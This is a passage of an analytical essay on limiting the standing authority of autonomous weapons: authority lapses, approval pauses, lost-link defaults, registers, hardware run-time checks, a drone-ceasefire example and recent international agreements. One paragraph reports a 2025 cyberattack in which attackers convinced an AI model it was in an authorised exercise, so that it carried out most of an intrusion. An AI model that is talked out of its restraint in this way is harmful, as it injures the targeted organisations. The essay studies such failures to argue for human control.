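Authority can also depend on conditions. A drone might have permission to fire only inside a certain area, at a certain type of target or at a certain alert level. It can check its own position, although an enemy may feed it false navigation signals. Somebody has to transmit the alert level, so designers must decide which level the drone should use when the last report is old. Linking authority to alert levels can increase the danger, as it did in Alaska in 1962, when the fighters that went to meet Maultsby carried nuclear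 missiles because the alert level had been raised. A safer design would loosen the limits only after a recent message and tighten them when no message came.

Another safeguard is to require the system to stop and ask for authorisation. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, proposes that a system should pause for a fixed time before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. The usual alternative is to let the system act while a person watches and can object. Oktenli points out that this is not real supervision if the system finishes before the person can react. However, the pause gives the target time to escape, and operators who receive hundreds of requests a day may start to approve them out of habit.

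The rule for what a system does when nobody answers matters as much as its duty to ask. General Grechko asked for permission before shooting down Major Anderson's plane, but fired when he got no answer. Oktenli's rule would have stopped him from firing.

Setting a weapon to default to a safe behavior when it loses its communications link applies the same principle as soon as contact fails, before any target appears. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, argues that a weapon that has lost all communications should generally not attack. Bell would allow exceptions for situations that commanders have examined before launch, within strict limits of area and time, provided the weapon can return to base or deactivate itself.

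Bell uses the land mine as a warning. A mine follows one of the simplest possible standing instructions, to explode when somebody steps on it, and in an ordinary mine that instruction has no end date. Armies valued mines because they were cheap and effective, but the mines kept killing farmers and children long after the wars ended. A drone runs out of fuel much sooner, so the comparison fits a munition that can wait on the ground or the seabed better than one that has to stay in the air. The drawback of Bell's default is that the commander loses the weapon while the link is down, and perhaps for good if it lands in enemy territory.

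### Knowing what is in force, and enforcing it

A leader who changes plans needs to know which standing instructions the change affects. Kennedy had no list of such instructions in 1962, and he changed the orders to the Jupiter crews only because he happened to think of them. A register would record each instruction in force, who issued it, what it permits, which machines carry it and when it ends.

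Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" that could supply the entries. It would be a signed document for an autonomous system that is going to act out of contact. The idea comes from medicine, where people state in advance which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Before signing, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and engineers. In the simulation, they would slow down fast systems, such as automatic cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrol craft, until a person could follow the decisions. The document would state the missions allowed and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the machine must record. More senior commanders would have to understand the directive for every system under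 them, at least in summary, and accept ultimate responsibility.

Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail to achieve what matters to patients, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every way it might develop. She answers that planners can restrict a machine to functions they can foresee. This helps them predict the machine's behaviour but not the political situation, which may change completely while the machine is away. Each directive is supposed to cover a specified period, but Devitt's list of contents doesn't include how to cancel one. A register would need to include this, along with an estimate of how long a cancellation would take to reach the machine.

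Such a register would take a lot of work to keep accurate, would be valuable to an enemy, and could grow so long that no leader would read it. In October 1962, an entry reading "air sampling, North Pole" would not have alarmed Kennedy. He would have needed to search for everything that might look to Moscow like an attack, and the air force had no reason to list its weather and sampling flights that way.

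The last proposal is a run-time check that blocks an act outside the machine's current authority just before it happens. Oktenli wants the check to sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware outside the model's control. His reason is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a capable model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations. If an enemy can persuade a model to drop its restraint, a safeguard inside the same model may fail too.

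The check would treat the model as a black box, so a unit could use it with software it did not build and cannot inspect. It would allow four outcomes: act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. A system might move or collect sensor data freely, but it would need a person's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure. This is a sensible way to divide decisions between the system and a person.

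The check has two weaknesses. It depends on the target being correctly identified, and a check that received Patriot's false missile symbol in 2003 would have treated firing as legitimate self-defence. Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. But he would let systems take low-stakes steps without approval, so something would still have to judge the series as a whole, and he does not explain how.

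### A drone and a ceasefire

Suppose a patrol drone takes off with authority to fire for 12 hours. It loses contact 3 hours after takeoff, a ceasefire begins 5 hours after takeoff, and the link stays down until the 12 hours are up. Without a safeguard, the drone can break the ceasefire for seven hours while following its instructions.

| Safeguard | What happens | Hours the drone can fire after the ceasefire | Hours it cannot fire before the ceasefire |
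|---|---|---|---|
| None | It patrols until hour 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Authority lapses 1 hour after last contact | It stops firing at hour 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Authority lapses 4 hours after last contact | It stops firing at hour 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Area limit | It patrols the permitted area until hour 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Alert-level limit, using the last level reported | It never hears that the level has changed | 7 | 0 |
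| Duty to ask, with silence meaning no | It finds targets but holds fire | 0 | 2 |
| Lost-link default of returning to base | It leaves at hour 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Register | It patrols until hour 12, but its commanders know | 7 | 0 |
| Run-time check against the original authority | The check passes every permitted shot | 7 | 0 |

The run-time check fails here because the drone's stored authority is still valid. It would work if it required fresh approval for each strike, as Oktenli proposes for the most serious ones, but then it would have the same effect as the duty to ask.

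The register may save lives even though it does not restrain the drone. At hour 5, the commanders can use it to see that one armed drone is out of contact, where the drone is supposed to be, and when its authority ends. They can then keep their own people away, send an aircraft to relay a recall, or warn the other side through a hotline. An enemy who has been warned is less likely to interpret a shot from the drone as a decision to resume the war.

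Nobody could have known at take-off that the authority to fire should end exactly two hours after the last contact, but a planner can still make a reasonable choice. Let *a* be the harm from an hour in which the drone should be able to fire but cannot, and *b* the harm from an hour in which it can fire but should not. Extending the authority is worthwhile as long as the chance that there is still no ceasefire, multiplied by *a*, exceeds the chance that there is one, multiplied by *b*. The authority should therefore end when the chance that a ceasefire has begun reaches a/(a + b).

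If a wrongful hour is nine times as bad as a lost one, that point comes when the chance that a ceasefire has begun reaches 10 per cent. In a war with a 1 per cent chance of a ceasefire each day, that takes about ten days, so a 12-hour authority is quite safe. If negotiations raise the chance to 5 per cent each hour, it takes about two hours. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that commanders should shorten every authority they can still change as soon as serious talks begin. A drone that has already lost contact will keep its longer authority.

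### If the enemy jams the link

The main objection to most of these safeguards is that if a force always waits for approval, an enemy can keep it from acting by jamming its communications. Feaver and Geers consider this the main argument for pre-delegation, and add that making communications strong enough to survive every attack would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all.

Bell replies that autonomy without limits produces brittle systems that an enemy can easily deceive, and may cause unintended escalation. Oktenli argues that commanders will not dare to use autonomous systems near the front unless they can set firm limits on them. Both points are good reasons to build limits into weapons, but neither does much to help a commander whose drones are flying home while enemy tanks advance.

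It would be better to vary the rule with the weapon. A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles should keep its authority to fire when headquarters goes silent, because the crew are still beside it and it fires only at things that are about to hit them. The case for letting a munition keep its authority is weaker when it is searching for targets deep in enemy territory. In the drone example, if losing an hour of authority during the war is as harmful as keeping it for an hour after a ceasefire, the authority should last until a ceasefire is as likely as not, which could easily be longer than the enemy can keep jamming.

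Engineers can also make it easier to stop a weapon than to steer it. An operator who approves each target usually needs video, which takes a lot of data, but a coded order to cease fire can be a few hundred bits that a transmitter repeats for hours. Other things being equal, a radio link that carries a thousandth of the data can withstand roughly a thousand times as much jamming power. A drone might therefore still receive a recall order when jamming prevents it from requesting instructions. The code has to be very hard to forge so that the enemy can't use it to stop the weapon.

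Jamming can also work against a force whose weapons keep firing when they lose contact. Someone who wants a ceasefire to collapse, such as a hostile government or an armed group left out of the talks, could jam the weapons just before it begins so that the order to stop firing doesn't reach them. The weapons would then break the ceasefire by continuing to follow their own side's earlier orders.

### Agreements between governments

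In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who worked on military AI, calls the statement encouraging but nonbinding. He found no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures, so the promise probably required little of the two leaders. He worries more about AI in the intelligence and conventional systems that shape what a leader believes. A president might make the final decision alone and still rely on an assessment that a language model had distorted. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options.

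By one account, Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes the understanding as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The difference matters because a drone using AI to fire at one truck would be covered by the first description but probably not by the second. Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview after returning from the talks, which is a weak basis for a military rule.

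Even a firm promise of human involvement would leave much of the problem of 1962 unsolved, because humans made every decision in that crisis, including Grechko's. The promise would also have to specify when a human must be involved, since an officer who signs a 12-hour authorization at take-off has arguably been involved in every shot that follows.

Written rules on autonomous weapons are still some way off. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

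Many governments had wanted more. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. They wanted a draft within a year, and a Peruvian diplomat then offered a compromise with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In late October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea needed the consent of only two governments, both of which had ships at risk.

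The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. If a treaty adopted that standard, a munition that had lost contact with its operators could meet it only if it had been built to stop by itself.
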